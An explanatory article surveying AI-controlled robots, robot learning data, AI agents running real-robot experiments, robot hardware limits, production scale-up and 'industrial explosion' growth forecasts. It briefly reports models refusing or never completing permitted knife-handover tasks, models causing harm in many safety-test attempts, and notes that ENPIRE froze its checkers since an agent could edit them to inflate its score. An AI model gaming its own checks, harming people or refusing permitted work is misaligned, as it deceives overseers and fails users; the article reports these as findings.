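Changing the controls is one way to test for memorised robot skills. Zhang and colleagues chose eight pick-up problems that Astra could normally solve. Astra still solved all eight when they turned the camera pictures upside down. When they reversed the directions of the coordinates, it solved four, and in one of these it noted that it had been confusing forward and back. When they shifted every movement by an average of 10 centimetres in a random direction, it solved three. A model that had only memorised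 one robot's routines would probably have done worse, although eight problems are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Astra made poor use of demonstrations. In 340 matched attempts, it succeeded 22.9% of the time with no example, 17.9% with one example from a different layout given as pictures and gripper positions, and 12.9% with the example given as text. Astra may have copied positions that no longer fitted. Its own experience was more useful. *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026) reports that Astra could work faster when it had information about the robot's structure, records of earlier successes or reusable control programs. This is closer to how a human operator improves, although Astra had to reread those records in each trial.

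### How fast could this spread?

Isola compares a language model controlling a robot to a puppeteer. Companies normally adapt a robot's software to one kind of machine and run it on board, so making robots more capable takes slow, deliberate engineering. A model in the cloud needs only access to a robot's sensors and motors. A car might then be as easy to control as a factory arm, and a software update could make a device intelligent that isn't today.

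Isola accepts that dedicated robot software still works much better on a given machine, but claims that general-purpose models could quickly bring moderate ability to a great many machines. Some of the tests support this. Opus 4.7 connected to an unfamiliar robot dog in minutes, a task that had taken one group of researchers until after lunch, and models have controlled several kinds of robot without retraining. Robot owners would still have to give permission for this to spread, and a connection that lets a model control a robot could also let in a hacker.

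Specialised models can also be delivered over the internet. In October 2026 two companies began offering ones that can control robots they haven't encountered before, one for two-armed robots and the other for single arms. Zhu and colleagues adapted both to a simulated safety test. The two-armed model finished 28% of tasks safely and the single-arm model none, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol finished 72%. Refusing dangerous instructions counts towards the score, so the difference reflects judgement as well as movement.

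Delay is a harder problem. Princeton PhD student Zeyu Shen told Williams that Astra is too slow to react to sudden changes. Yale PhD student Haoxiang You said of Astra, "Currently it's not very useful." Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich was more optimistic and thought a single large model might eventually handle both reasoning and movement.

A slow model can avoid some of the delay by writing a fast program. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, Astra played a simulated piano with two robot hands by writing code that issued commands for 45 joints every 0.05 seconds. Astra improved the program between attempts. This works when the model can anticipate what will happen, as with a fixed piece of music. It is less useful for unexpected events, such as someone reaching across the table, unless the program already allows for them.

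Another solution is to keep a specialised model for the fast movements. The robotics company Galbot had π0.5 propose short sequences of movements, which Astra accepted or corrected. Zhu and colleagues report that this substantially raised success on RoboDojo. But it depends on a model trained on robot data, so it gives up part of Isola's advantage.

Cost is probably a more temporary objection. In Zhu and colleagues' simulated tests, an attempt with Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol took about four minutes and cost 79 cents on average. If a person earning $20 an hour needs ten seconds to move a cup, their time costs less than six cents, so the model costs about 14 times as much and takes about 25 times as long. But GPT-6.2 Sol scored only one point below GPT-6.2 Astra on the physical arms and costs a quarter as much per unit of text. If it needs a similar amount of text per task, most of the difference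 in cost between the model and a person could disappear within a few model generations.

Reliability matters more when people are nearby. Zhu and colleagues found that six general-purpose models caused harm, or created an obvious risk of it, in 9% to 77% of attempts, depending on the model and setting. For example, Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. The models could also be too cautious. When controlling a physical robot that had to hand a small knife to a person or move a cleaver around someone's hand, four of the leading models never completed the task safely and often didn't start, although Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined such tasks in simulation.

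Precision was Astra's clearest weakness, but there are signs of rapid progress. Playground found no measurable improvement on precision tasks in the year to August 2026. In the next three months, the leading system's odds of beating the fixed reference model rose 21-fold. Such a large multiple is easier to reach from a low starting point and doesn't mean precision tasks are now reliable. Across five benchmarks, the share of all tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% over the same three months.

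Playground calculates that if the pace since September continues, the top system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark within a year, taking minutes and costing about $12 per task. This forecast extends a three-month trend over a full year. Playground also sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in the subject. Even if the forecast is right, each task would cost as much as 36 minutes of human work at $20 an hour.

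## How far can AI research speed up robotics?

A general-purpose model could also help by doing a robotics researcher's work, writing training code, improving simulators and planning experiments, while a small, fast model on the robot controlled its movements. This would avoid the delay and cost of having the general-purpose model control the robot directly. Today's models are also much better at programming than at controlling robots, so they may contribute more as researchers.

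Better general-purpose models used to do little for robotics. ameliakmichael, an essayist on Substack, explains that robotics laboratories mostly scale up their own models on their own data. They use small vision-language models to interpret commands and identify objects, and existing ones do that well enough, so a new frontier model doesn't usually lead to a better robot. AI that carried out robotics research would help more directly. How much time it saved would depend on whether data, computing power, trials on real robots or the hardware is slowing robotics down.

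### Collecting the training data

According to Inference Magazine, there are three ways to deal with the shortage of robot data: collect more, learn more from each example, or build simulated worlds realistic enough to train in. Automated researchers could help most with learning methods and simulators, because much of that work is programming. Collecting data takes people or robots, as in Google's "arm farm", where robots attempted tasks around the clock until Google closed it.

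In teleoperation, an operator repeats a 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times, and a network learns to imitate the recordings. The operator either moves a second copy of the robot by hand or uses a headset with hand controllers. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks quotes Benjie Holson's list of the method's limits: the operator can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists, has no sense of touch, can do little more with the fingers than open and close them, and works to a precision of about 1 to 3 centimetres. That is good enough for folding towels. Better algorithms can learn more from such recordings, but they can't recover forces that weren't measured.

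People can also record their own hands without a robot. Tesla's data workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts and pick things up. The robotics company Generalist gives people cheap wearable devices and has recorded millions of activities. When it announced its model GEN-1 in April 2026, it had more than half a million hours of data. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to record that much, but a thousand people could do it in three months. Collecting data on this scale depends mostly on money and organisation, and a superintelligent researcher couldn't make people do the recorded tasks any faster.

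Generalist trained GEN-1's base model without any robot data, then added about an hour of robot data for each task. The table compares GEN-1 with the earlier GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 without pretraining.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

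Generalist's advertised improvement from 64% to 99% matches the average of these three tasks. GEN-1 also took 12 seconds to fold a box, down from 34. At that speed, a robot that never paused and failed 1% of the time would spoil about three boxes an hour, which only some factories could accept. Generalist says GEN-1 falls short of 99% on some of the tasks it has tried, and that some tasks would need a higher success rate.

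The amount of data robots need to learn each task is falling quickly. In *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026), Generalist put a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds into the model's short-term memory, and the robot attempted the task immediately. It succeeded 59% of the time across ten simple tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. With five minutes of data per task and ten small training updates, it succeeded 83% of the time. Those updates changed the model's internal numbers by less than 0.15%, which suggests that it had already learned most of what it needed from the general recordings.

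GEN-1.5 could also copy some tasks from a demonstration by a simulated robot, although its pretraining contained no simulation. An AI researcher could therefore produce some demonstrations entirely on a computer. But these are short tasks, and 83% is far below what a factory needs.

Physical Intelligence has tried to reduce the data its model needs by getting it to recombine skills it already has. ForkLog's *Former Google Engineers Unveil AI for Robots with ‘Untrained’ Skills* quotes the company's claims that π0.7, from April 2026, could fold shirts with a new robot for which the company had no shirt-folding data, and work out how to use an appliance when a person coached it in words. The model is small, with about 5 billion parameters. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the company credits its training recipe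 rather than the model's design, and describes the results as early signs. If the recipe matters most, that is encouraging for automated research, because AI can search for better recipes by writing code.

Robots at work are another source of data. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot running one of Physical Intelligence's models at a commercial cleaner worked autonomously 92% of the time. At that rate, it would not be autonomous for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Those minutes provide examples of failure, which recorded demonstrations usually lack. According to Sacra, outside developers have been able since October to upload data from their own robots and adapt the company's model to it. This supply of data can grow only as fast as the number of robots in use.

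Collecting broad data helps even when the robot's job is narrow. *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), describes a Toyota Research Institute comparison of 1,800 attempts on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. A model with broad pretraining matched or beat single-task specialists on nearly every task. In Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, more pretraining data also improved real-robot success with task-specific data held at 5.6 hours.

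Holson estimates that each step towards generality, such as coping with a different table or different lighting, takes about ten times as much data. A training method that learned ten times as much from each example would therefore offset the extra data needed for one such step. Generalist says that GEN-1, which came five months after GEN-0, matched it in some tests with a tenth of the task-specific data. But GEN-1 had more pretraining data and computation as well as better algorithms, so the result doesn't show what better algorithms alone could do.

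### Computing power

Epoch AI concludes that computing power doesn't seem to be limiting robot manipulation. In its data, which end in mid-2025, the largest manipulation models typically used about 1% as much training computation as leading models in other fields. Some used much less. Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, from June 2025, took about 6 × 10²³ operations to train, while xAI's Grok 4, released a month later, took about 5 × 10²⁶, more than 800 times as many.

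A robotics company with enough data and money could therefore train a far larger model without waiting for new chips. Epoch AI's trend line shows training compute for manipulation models growing about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate a hundredfold increase takes about three years, but such a company could make the same increase in a single training run.

More computation might still help, since there are other reasons for its low use. Robotics start-ups have smaller budgets than the leading language-model companies, and a larger model is harder to run fast enough on a robot. Generalist kept GEN-1.5 in pretraining for more than eight months because it was still improving, so computation may start to matter more as datasets grow. Automated researchers could then work on getting more out of the same chips, which is one of the things AI developers already want from them.

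### AI running experiments on real robots

An automated researcher still has to test its ideas. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley let coding agents run these tests on physical robots. The team built eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, cameras, one graphics card and its own agent.

People helped set up each task by recording a few minutes of successes and failures and specifying how accurate and fast the checking had to be. An agent then wrote a program to tell success from failure. For a zip tie, the program checked from two camera angles whether the strap had gone through the head, and took less than 150 milliseconds. Agents also wrote the code for resetting the scene and keeping the arms inside a safe area. Once people were satisfied, the researchers froze these programs. Freezing them matters because an agent that could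 edit its own checker might raise its score without improving the robot.

After that, the agents worked without human help, repeating four steps:

1. **Reset.** The robot finds the parts and puts them back, often at the start of the hardest step. For example, it picks up a pin and holds it above the hole.
2. **Attempt.** The current control program or neural network tries the task while the station records video, joint positions and forces.
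3. **Check.** The frozen program marks the attempt as a success or a failure.
4. **Revise.** The agent studies the recordings, reads research papers if it wants to, changes the training code or the control program, and starts again.

The agents could use imitation, reinforcement learning, hand-written rules or a mixture. They shared their code, so an agent at one station could copy a change that had worked at another. The robots' grippers had a force limit, so a bad attempt usually made the gripper stall instead of breaking something.

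The four tasks were pushing a T-shaped block into position, inserting pins into 4-millimetre holes, seating a graphics processor in its socket, and cutting the tail off a zip tie. Xiao and colleagues report a 99% success rate on tasks including the block, the pins and the zip tie, but they counted an attempt as successful if the robot finished within eight retries. A robot that succeeded on only about 40% of tries would reach 99% this way if the tries were independent. They weren't, because the robot could react to its last mistake, and recovering from mistakes is a useful skill. Even so, 99% within eight retries is a much less demanding standard than 99% on the first try. In the pin task, the reset code also picked up the pin, so the score covers only the insertion.

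All three agents in the comparison, which used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, solved the block-pushing task in simulation by writing control rules. Two of them failed with the same approach on the real robot, where friction and contact varied between attempts in ways the simulator hadn't shown. All three models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so newer agents may do better, but the real block will still slide less predictably than the simulated one.

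More robots made research faster, though not in proportion. Going from one station to eight cut the time for the block task from about five hours to two, and for the pins from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. The block task therefore required about 16 robot-hours of access instead of five. The eight agents tried some ideas that led nowhere and spent time reading one another's work, and their robots were idle more often. Token use, the amount of text the models processed, rose roughly in line with the number of robots up to four, then jumped at eight. The total number of tokens needed to reach a working policy also rose much faster than the time fell.

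Thinking and coding faster could save only the time these robots spend idle. Suppose a robot moves for a fraction *u* of the research time and the AI spends the rest thinking and coding. An AI that did its part instantly could finish the same trials at most 1/*u* times as fast. If the robot moves half the time, the work could go at most twice as fast. Exceeding this limit would require fewer trials, shorter trials, or more robots.

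Good ideas can reduce the number of trials. In the pin task, keeping reinforcement learning close to the demonstrated behaviour raised the average success rate by 10.8 percentage points, while later refinements added about one point each. A better researcher might have tried the larger improvement first. Agents could also learn from earlier projects. When Xiao and colleagues gave agents a written summary of the pin research, the agents reached a high success rate on the graphics processor task.

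Simulation can remove most of the physical trials for some tasks. In *RESET* (2026), a coding agent practises in a simulated copy of the robot's surroundings before a real robot runs its program. In one case, the simulated robot held an apple beside a bowl instead of putting it in. The agent replaced a single arm movement with a series of attempts at decreasing heights, and the apple went in. The finished programs ran on real robots without changes or further calls to a language model. Three robots ran all eight tasks this way, and a Unitree G1 humanoid ran four. However, apples and cups can be handled imprecisely, and ENPIRE's block shows what can go wrong when friction matters.

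Resetting is a dull but important problem. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) compares writing reset code in advance, as ENPIRE does, with having a model plan each reset. Written code takes little compute to run but covers only the situations its author expected. Planning can handle surprises, such as a part that has rolled under the robot, but requires a model call and a check every time. Neither method can reverse a change like cracking an egg, so research on cooking would still need a supply of eggs and someone to clean the pan.

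Comparing robot models across laboratories is slow for similar reasons. itcanthink's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes a benchmark that relies on volunteers to test pairs of models on their own robots. Some teams that signed up often didn't complete the tests they had agreed to do, a problem that using AI agents would avoid.

### Can better software make up for poor hands?

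Robot hands are weak as well as short of touch sensors, according to Inference Magazine. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can lift 9 kilograms and the five-fingered Shadow hand 4. These figures and the sensor counts date from 2025 or earlier, and Robonaut 2 went to the International Space Station in 2011, so they are a poor guide to the best hands of late 2026. Hand strength matters less when a robot doesn't need fingers. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which has one large arm, unloads heavy boxes in warehouses, apparently faster than people.

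Brooks thinks touch is the real obstacle. In his September 2025 essay, he argues that machine learning has succeeded only where engineers already knew how to prepare the data. Speech recognition starts by splitting sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to keep speech intelligible. Image recognition uses networks modelled on the visual cortex. Language models break text into tokens, and writing was already a way of storing language. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back, so Brooks thinks companies training humanoids on video are collecting the wrong data.

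Human touch is complicated. Each fingertip has about 1,000 pressure receptors, and biologists have found 15 families of neurons involved in touch, some of which detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Brooks describes an experiment at Umeå University in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When her fingertips were anaesthetised, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took four times as long.

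He also doubts that robots are learning the right kind of skill. Most systems learn a policy, a rule that turns current sensor readings into the next movement. Brooks suspects that people instead follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. If so, robots would need different methods as well as different data. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

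The match experiment can also support the opposite conclusion. The woman was slow and clumsy without feeling in her fingertips, but she still lit the match. She did have the rest of her sense of force and a lifetime of practice. Cameras may be able to replace some of what she lost. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson explains that a wrist camera can show the gripper's rubber fingers bending and the object deforming, so the model can infer the force. When a robot spreads peanut butter, for example, the camera can show the knife pressing into the bread.

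Brooks had used Holson's 15 household challenges to show how far robots were from human dexterity, but Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within about three months. The results weaken the claim that video can't teach tasks of this kind, although the success rates were too modest to show general dexterity. Brooks has a commercial interest in scepticism about humanoids because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and Physical Intelligence has a commercial interest in optimism about cameras.

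Byrnes's teleoperation argument is a broader reply. Operators get little or no touch feedback when they record demonstrations, so existing grippers can do every task that a robot learns this way with almost no sense of touch. These tasks include a lot of folding, packing, wiping and loading. The argument doesn't cover tasks that operators can't do well by teleoperation, and a robot that can do a task for an hour may still wear out within a month.

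Brooks's case is strongest on durability. Robot makers have sold two-fingered grippers since the 1960s, and one German company sells more than 1,000 kinds. But he says nobody has made jointed fingers with enough strength, toughness and working life for industrial use. Better control software could reduce wear by making the hand grip more gently, but it can't make a tendon or gearbox last indefinitely.

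The motors in today's robots also have limits. They deliver little turning force for their weight, react slowly and perform worse at smaller sizes, which is a problem for robot fingers. The UK's research agency ARIA is funding alternatives, including materials that contract like muscle, layers of liquid droplets that squeeze together when a current flows, and magnets in place of gears. Other ARIA projects are developing artificial skin. One uses a material whose conductivity changes with pressure, and another detects contact through changes in a magnetic field.

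AI could suggest new materials, decide where to put the sensors and simplify the wiring. Inference Magazine expects it to reduce the number of prototypes but not to eliminate them, because no simulation can fully replace a month of hard use. Suppose that designing a new hand takes eight weeks, building it takes four, and testing it for wear takes another four. If AI reduced the design work to a day, each round would take about eight weeks instead of 16. If good simulations also cut the number of rounds from six to two, the whole project would shrink from nearly two years to about four months. Most of the remaining time would be building and wear testing, which a laboratory could shorten only with faster workshops or harsher tests.

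The speedup therefore depends mainly on how many rounds of prototypes AI could avoid. Brooks estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. That estimate is based on research by people, who spend much of the time on false starts. An AI that avoided most of them could be much faster, but nobody has yet shown that AI can do this for robot hands.

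### Where robots already work on their own

Rivière and Denain rated robots on 14 tasks in February 2026. They excluded machines that follow a script or have a remote operator, which rules out most industrial robots.

| Stage | Tasks | Reliability and speed |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Picking varied warehouse items; underwater inspection | Above 99% in warehouses, according to roboticists; close to human speed |
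| Pilot | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food | Reliable within small areas, though wheeled delivery robots sometimes get stuck |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom | About 95% on packages at a quarter of human speed; 95% on T-shirts and 75% on jeans |
| Serious limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out rubbish | Often low or unknown; 83% for threading shoelaces through eyelets |
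| Early research | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking simple meals | Robots have shown only parts of the task |

Robots do best where conditions are controlled or small errors don't matter. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when picking up a glass. Amazon's Vulcan can handle books and bags of sweets because Amazon designed the workspace around it and keeps people out.

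The same difference appears within a single task. DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of them passed quality checks. Towels from a commercial laundry are more alike than a household's washing, which includes inside-out sleeves and fitted sheets. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. If this is profitable, it would be an early challenge to Brooks's forecast. But no robot had attempted in full the survey's harder version of the task, which is working inside a cramped PC case.

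Rivière and Denain consider transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places, a bigger obstacle than speed. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, and the survey suggests that working 20 hours a day can compensate. It compensates only partly, because 20 hours is just two and a half times an eight-hour shift. A robot that takes four times as long as a person would still do less in a day than one worker. Slowness matters less in a home, where the owner can leave the robot folding laundry and go out.

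The survey predates GEN-1, π0.7 and ENPIRE. GEN-1 and π0.7 concern transfer and the data it requires, and if their results hold up outside the companies' own tests, some of these ratings are already too low. Holson has cut his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. He doesn't go lower because a laboratory success can take many years to become a product. Waymo had cars on the road in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

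Part of that delay comes from statistics, and a cleverer AI can't remove it. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 successes in a row. At 40 shirts an hour, the rate for one of DYNA's models, that takes 75 hours. For a dangerous mistake that must happen less than once in a million attempts, the tester needs about three million attempts without one, which would take 75,000 hours. Working around the clock, one robot would need more than eight years, but a hundred could finish in about a month.

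## How fast could a large robot workforce be built?

If developers finish that testing and have a controller that can do most manual work, they could copy the software to every existing robot within days, but manufacturers would still have to build most of the robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how long that would take with human engineers, managers and factory workers. The study, written for Epoch AI, mostly leaves out superintelligent management and robots that build other robots, so it is a useful baseline for comparison with faster forecasts.

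### Where production stands

Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output had been doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière distrust this trend because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, not for work. They give more weight to the trend in four-legged robots, which companies buy for inspection and security. Output of four-legged robots reached about 81,000, doubling every ten months, and the cheapest now cost about $1,600. Robot arms are a mature product, and their output would take eight years to double at the recent rate.

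The humanoid trend has held up so far. It implied about 64,000 robots in 2026, and China's official figures for the first half of the year suggest the total will be higher. However, the two counts may not cover the same machines, and rising sales don't show that the robots are useful.

Individual companies have had mixed results. Figure says it went from building one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days and has made more than 350 of its third-generation model. At one an hour, day and night, it would make almost 9,000 a year. Tesla gave investors no production number for Optimus in July 2026, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). The company was still installing its first production lines, and Elon Musk called Optimus "the hardest product to scale manufacturing that we've ever made".

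### What a surge in demand could do

A robot that could cheaply replace a manual worker would be in almost unlimited demand. To estimate how that demand would affect production, Denain and Rivière looked at earlier shocks, mostly wars. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year before and after each shock.

| Product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
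| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 |

In the cases they consider most comparable, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Production of four-legged robots was already growing about 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by 2.2 gives about fivefold growth a year, or a doubling roughly every five months. For mature products such as robot arms and drones, they estimate a doubling every 10 to 16 months.

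Robot production could grow more slowly or more quickly than these comparisons suggest. A wartime government can order a car factory to make tanks, but governments may not give such orders in a robot boom. On the other hand, robots that could do much of the world's manual work would be worth far more than artillery shells, so investors would have a stronger reason to remove obstacles to production.

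### Factories and gearboxes

Tesla's Shanghai factory made its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take six to nine months to build with unlimited money. A new factory in most Western countries takes two years or more, though a company could convert an existing car plant in six to ten months.

One estimate of how many factories the world would need starts from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant owned by the humanoid maker Agility. Agility is aiming for 10,000 robots a year, and the estimate assumes it will reach 60% of that. At that output per square foot, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 Tesla-scale factories. Building the factories would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000.

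However, RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. Even at the rate of 500, making ten million humanoids a year would require about 1.4 billion square feet of factory space. But the assumed output per square foot is reasonable for a mature product, because car factories already make about as many vehicles per square foot.

Most parts are plentiful. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the cameras the world makes. The scarcest parts are reducers, precision gearboxes that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong rotation needed to lift a limb. A typical humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers bought the entire supply.

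Better hands would make the reducer shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers adopted similar designs, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière expect output to quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think a surge in demand could increase it 10- to 30-fold.

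The table shows estimates of the yearly production rates the world could reach by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027.

| Robot type | Made in 2025 | Clearly achievable | More ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million; above 15 million only if things go unusually well |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million, with 20 million near the limit |
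| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million; a billion would be very hard |

They make no such estimate for wheeled robots or arms. Based on the historical cases alone, they think production of drones and wheeled robots could reach 150 to 600 million a year. At their doubling times for mature products, arm production would grow from under 700,000 a year to between three and eight million.

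The humanoid figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million estimated from the historical cases, because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. Billions of people do physical work, and even at ten million robots a year, building a billion would take a century. Robots could replace most manual labour within a few decades only if production kept growing. The main reason to expect such growth is that robots could help to build more robots.

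### The three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought calls this feedback an industrial explosion and divides it into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Forethought estimates that better instructions could roughly double the output of the average worker, that better management could triple it, and that moving office workers into manual jobs could double the manual workforce. Together these gains would multiply physical output by 12, which Forethought rounds to about ten.

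The tenfold estimate may be too high for heavy industry. In the discussion under Forethought's post, a reader pointed out that metal and chemical plants already run around the clock, so better-instructed workers could add little, and that making more goods would take more material. The reader thought a tenfold gain was feasible only if factories switched to more valuable products, such as robots instead of cars. Another reader thought the estimate might be too low for poor countries, where workers are much further from the best standards, and the author who replied agreed.

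In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Some machines would dig ore, others would make parts or assemble factories, and together they could reproduce the whole system without any single robot needing to copy itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoids because existing equipment fits human bodies, but more specialised machines would probably replace them.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things. Small objects can grow faster because they have more surface area relative to their mass through which to absorb material. Populations of bacteria can double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Forethought bases its estimate more on the animals, because bacteria may be too simple to build a modern economy, and concludes that the stock of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

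One reader objected that living things grow quickly because their raw materials are easy to use. An animal eats ready-made organic compounds and uses about one megajoule per kilogram of growth, whereas making machinery from ore takes about 100. The author replied that duckweed makes its own food and still doubles within days. The reader answered that duckweed gets its carbon and minerals from air and water, and doesn't have to purify rock. Biology is therefore good evidence that some carbon-based machines could multiply quickly, but weaker evidence that machines made of steel and copper could.

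### How long would the first doubling take?

The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought makes two estimates of how much faster a doubling could be with today's physical technology and plenty of AI as capable as top human experts.

The first estimate compares the value of manufacturing equipment with what it produces. US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. Forethought gives both figures in billions, but manufacturing is about a tenth of an economy then worth around $26 trillion, so it must mean trillions. The ratio is the same either way:

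5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

If manufacturers used all their output to build more factories and machines, they would double their capital in about two years. Forethought thinks AI management could make this two to four times faster, so a doubling would take six months to a year. The calculation leaves out the cost of human labour, but Forethought expects round-the-clock operation to more than make up for that.

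*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a separate analysis of current production methods, reaches similar results. It estimates a doubling time of 1.1 years if factories run as they do today, 0.82 years with wartime staffing, and 0.50 years if every machine runs every hour of the week. A fully automated economy would probably fall between the last two figures.

The second estimate is how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot could work three times as many hours and be twice as productive, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000 to make, then:

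100,000 ÷ 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months

This is too optimistic because the $100,000 pays for only a small part of the factory. Companies normally spread the cost of a factory over many years of production. If the number of robots doubles every year, there isn't time to do that, and each robot has to cover far more of the cost of new factories. Forethought explains this adjustment in words, but it can also be written as an equation. Let *T* be the doubling time in years and *f* the share of the robot's cost that pays for factories and equipment, normally spread over ten years:

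240,000 × *T* = 100,000 × (1 − *f* + 10*f* ÷ *T*)

*T* is about 1.1 years if factories account for a fifth of the cost, about 1.6 if they account for half, and about two if they account for all of it. These values match Forethought's adjusted range of one to two years. Forethought then reduces the estimate to about a year or less, because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the robot's cost.

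The result depends heavily on the price of the robot. According to The Robot Report, one leading developer's cost is several hundred thousand dollars per humanoid. At $300,000, the simple payback time would be 15 months instead of five. Cheaper Chinese robots would pay for themselves faster if they could do the same work, but they are less capable. The estimate also uses today's wages, but the value of a robot's work would probably fall as millions of robots competed for the same jobs.

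The first method is more convincing because it covers factories, machines and buildings as well as robots, and Forethought also gives it more weight. But one year is only a rough figure, since Forethought describes the first doubling as taking "on the order of a year" in one place and "a few years" in another.

### How quickly could growth accelerate?

If engineers learn to make robots with half the effort, the same workforce can build twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. In many industries, costs fall by a fairly steady percentage each time total production doubles. Forethought collected estimates of how many doublings it takes to halve the cost: 1 to 2.5 for computer hardware, 1 to 10 for chemicals, 2 to 10 for energy and farming, and about 3 for the economy as a whole.

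One estimate for computer chips is only 0.2, but it counts doublings of total research spending rather than of chips produced, so it isn't comparable with most of the others. A reader who thought it must be wrong was comparing it with the fall in the cost of a transistor each time production doubles, which is only 20–30%. For robots, Forethought expects between one and five doublings.

Suppose the first doubling takes one year and growth becomes twice as fast after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 1.5 years and the three after that take 0.75 years. A million robots would therefore become 512 million in 5.25 years. The table shows how the result changes with the learning rate.

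| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Time for nine doublings | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 2 years |
| 3 | 5.25 years | 6 years |
| 5 | 7 years | 10 years |
| Growth never speeds up | 9 years | No limit |

The last column is impossible because nobody can build infinitely many robots by a fixed date. Energy would eventually limit the number of robots. Forethought calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoids, if each used as much energy as a human body. Reaching that number from 100,000 robots would take 30 doublings. The last few would take about 17 hours each if growth sped up after every three doublings, and the last would take less than a tenth of a second if growth sped up after every doubling. No factory can work that fast, so the learning curve would have to flatten long before robots used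 up the energy.

The part of the economy that is hardest to speed up may also slow growth much earlier. Forethought acknowledges that factories, machines or infrastructure could improve more slowly than robots and delay everything that depends on them.

### What could slow it down?

Consumption would slow the growth of the robot workforce. Forethought's calculation assumes that people reinvest everything the robots produce. One author noted in the discussion that people currently reinvest only about 20% of output and consume the rest. If that continued, each doubling would take five times as long, and the nine doublings that take 5.25 years in the calculation would take about 26. A government could require a higher rate, and investors might choose one if returns were high enough, but full reinvestment would leave nothing for people to consume.

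Energy could also slow the early doublings. A reader cited research showing that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy used to make it, so factories running entirely on new solar panels couldn't double faster than that. A wind turbine takes about half a year, and adding energy storage would lengthen both times. Another reader replied that solar-powered growth can be much faster, as it is in duckweed, and that AI might develop fusion. The limit applies to current panels, and robot makers could avoid it for a while by using the existing grid.

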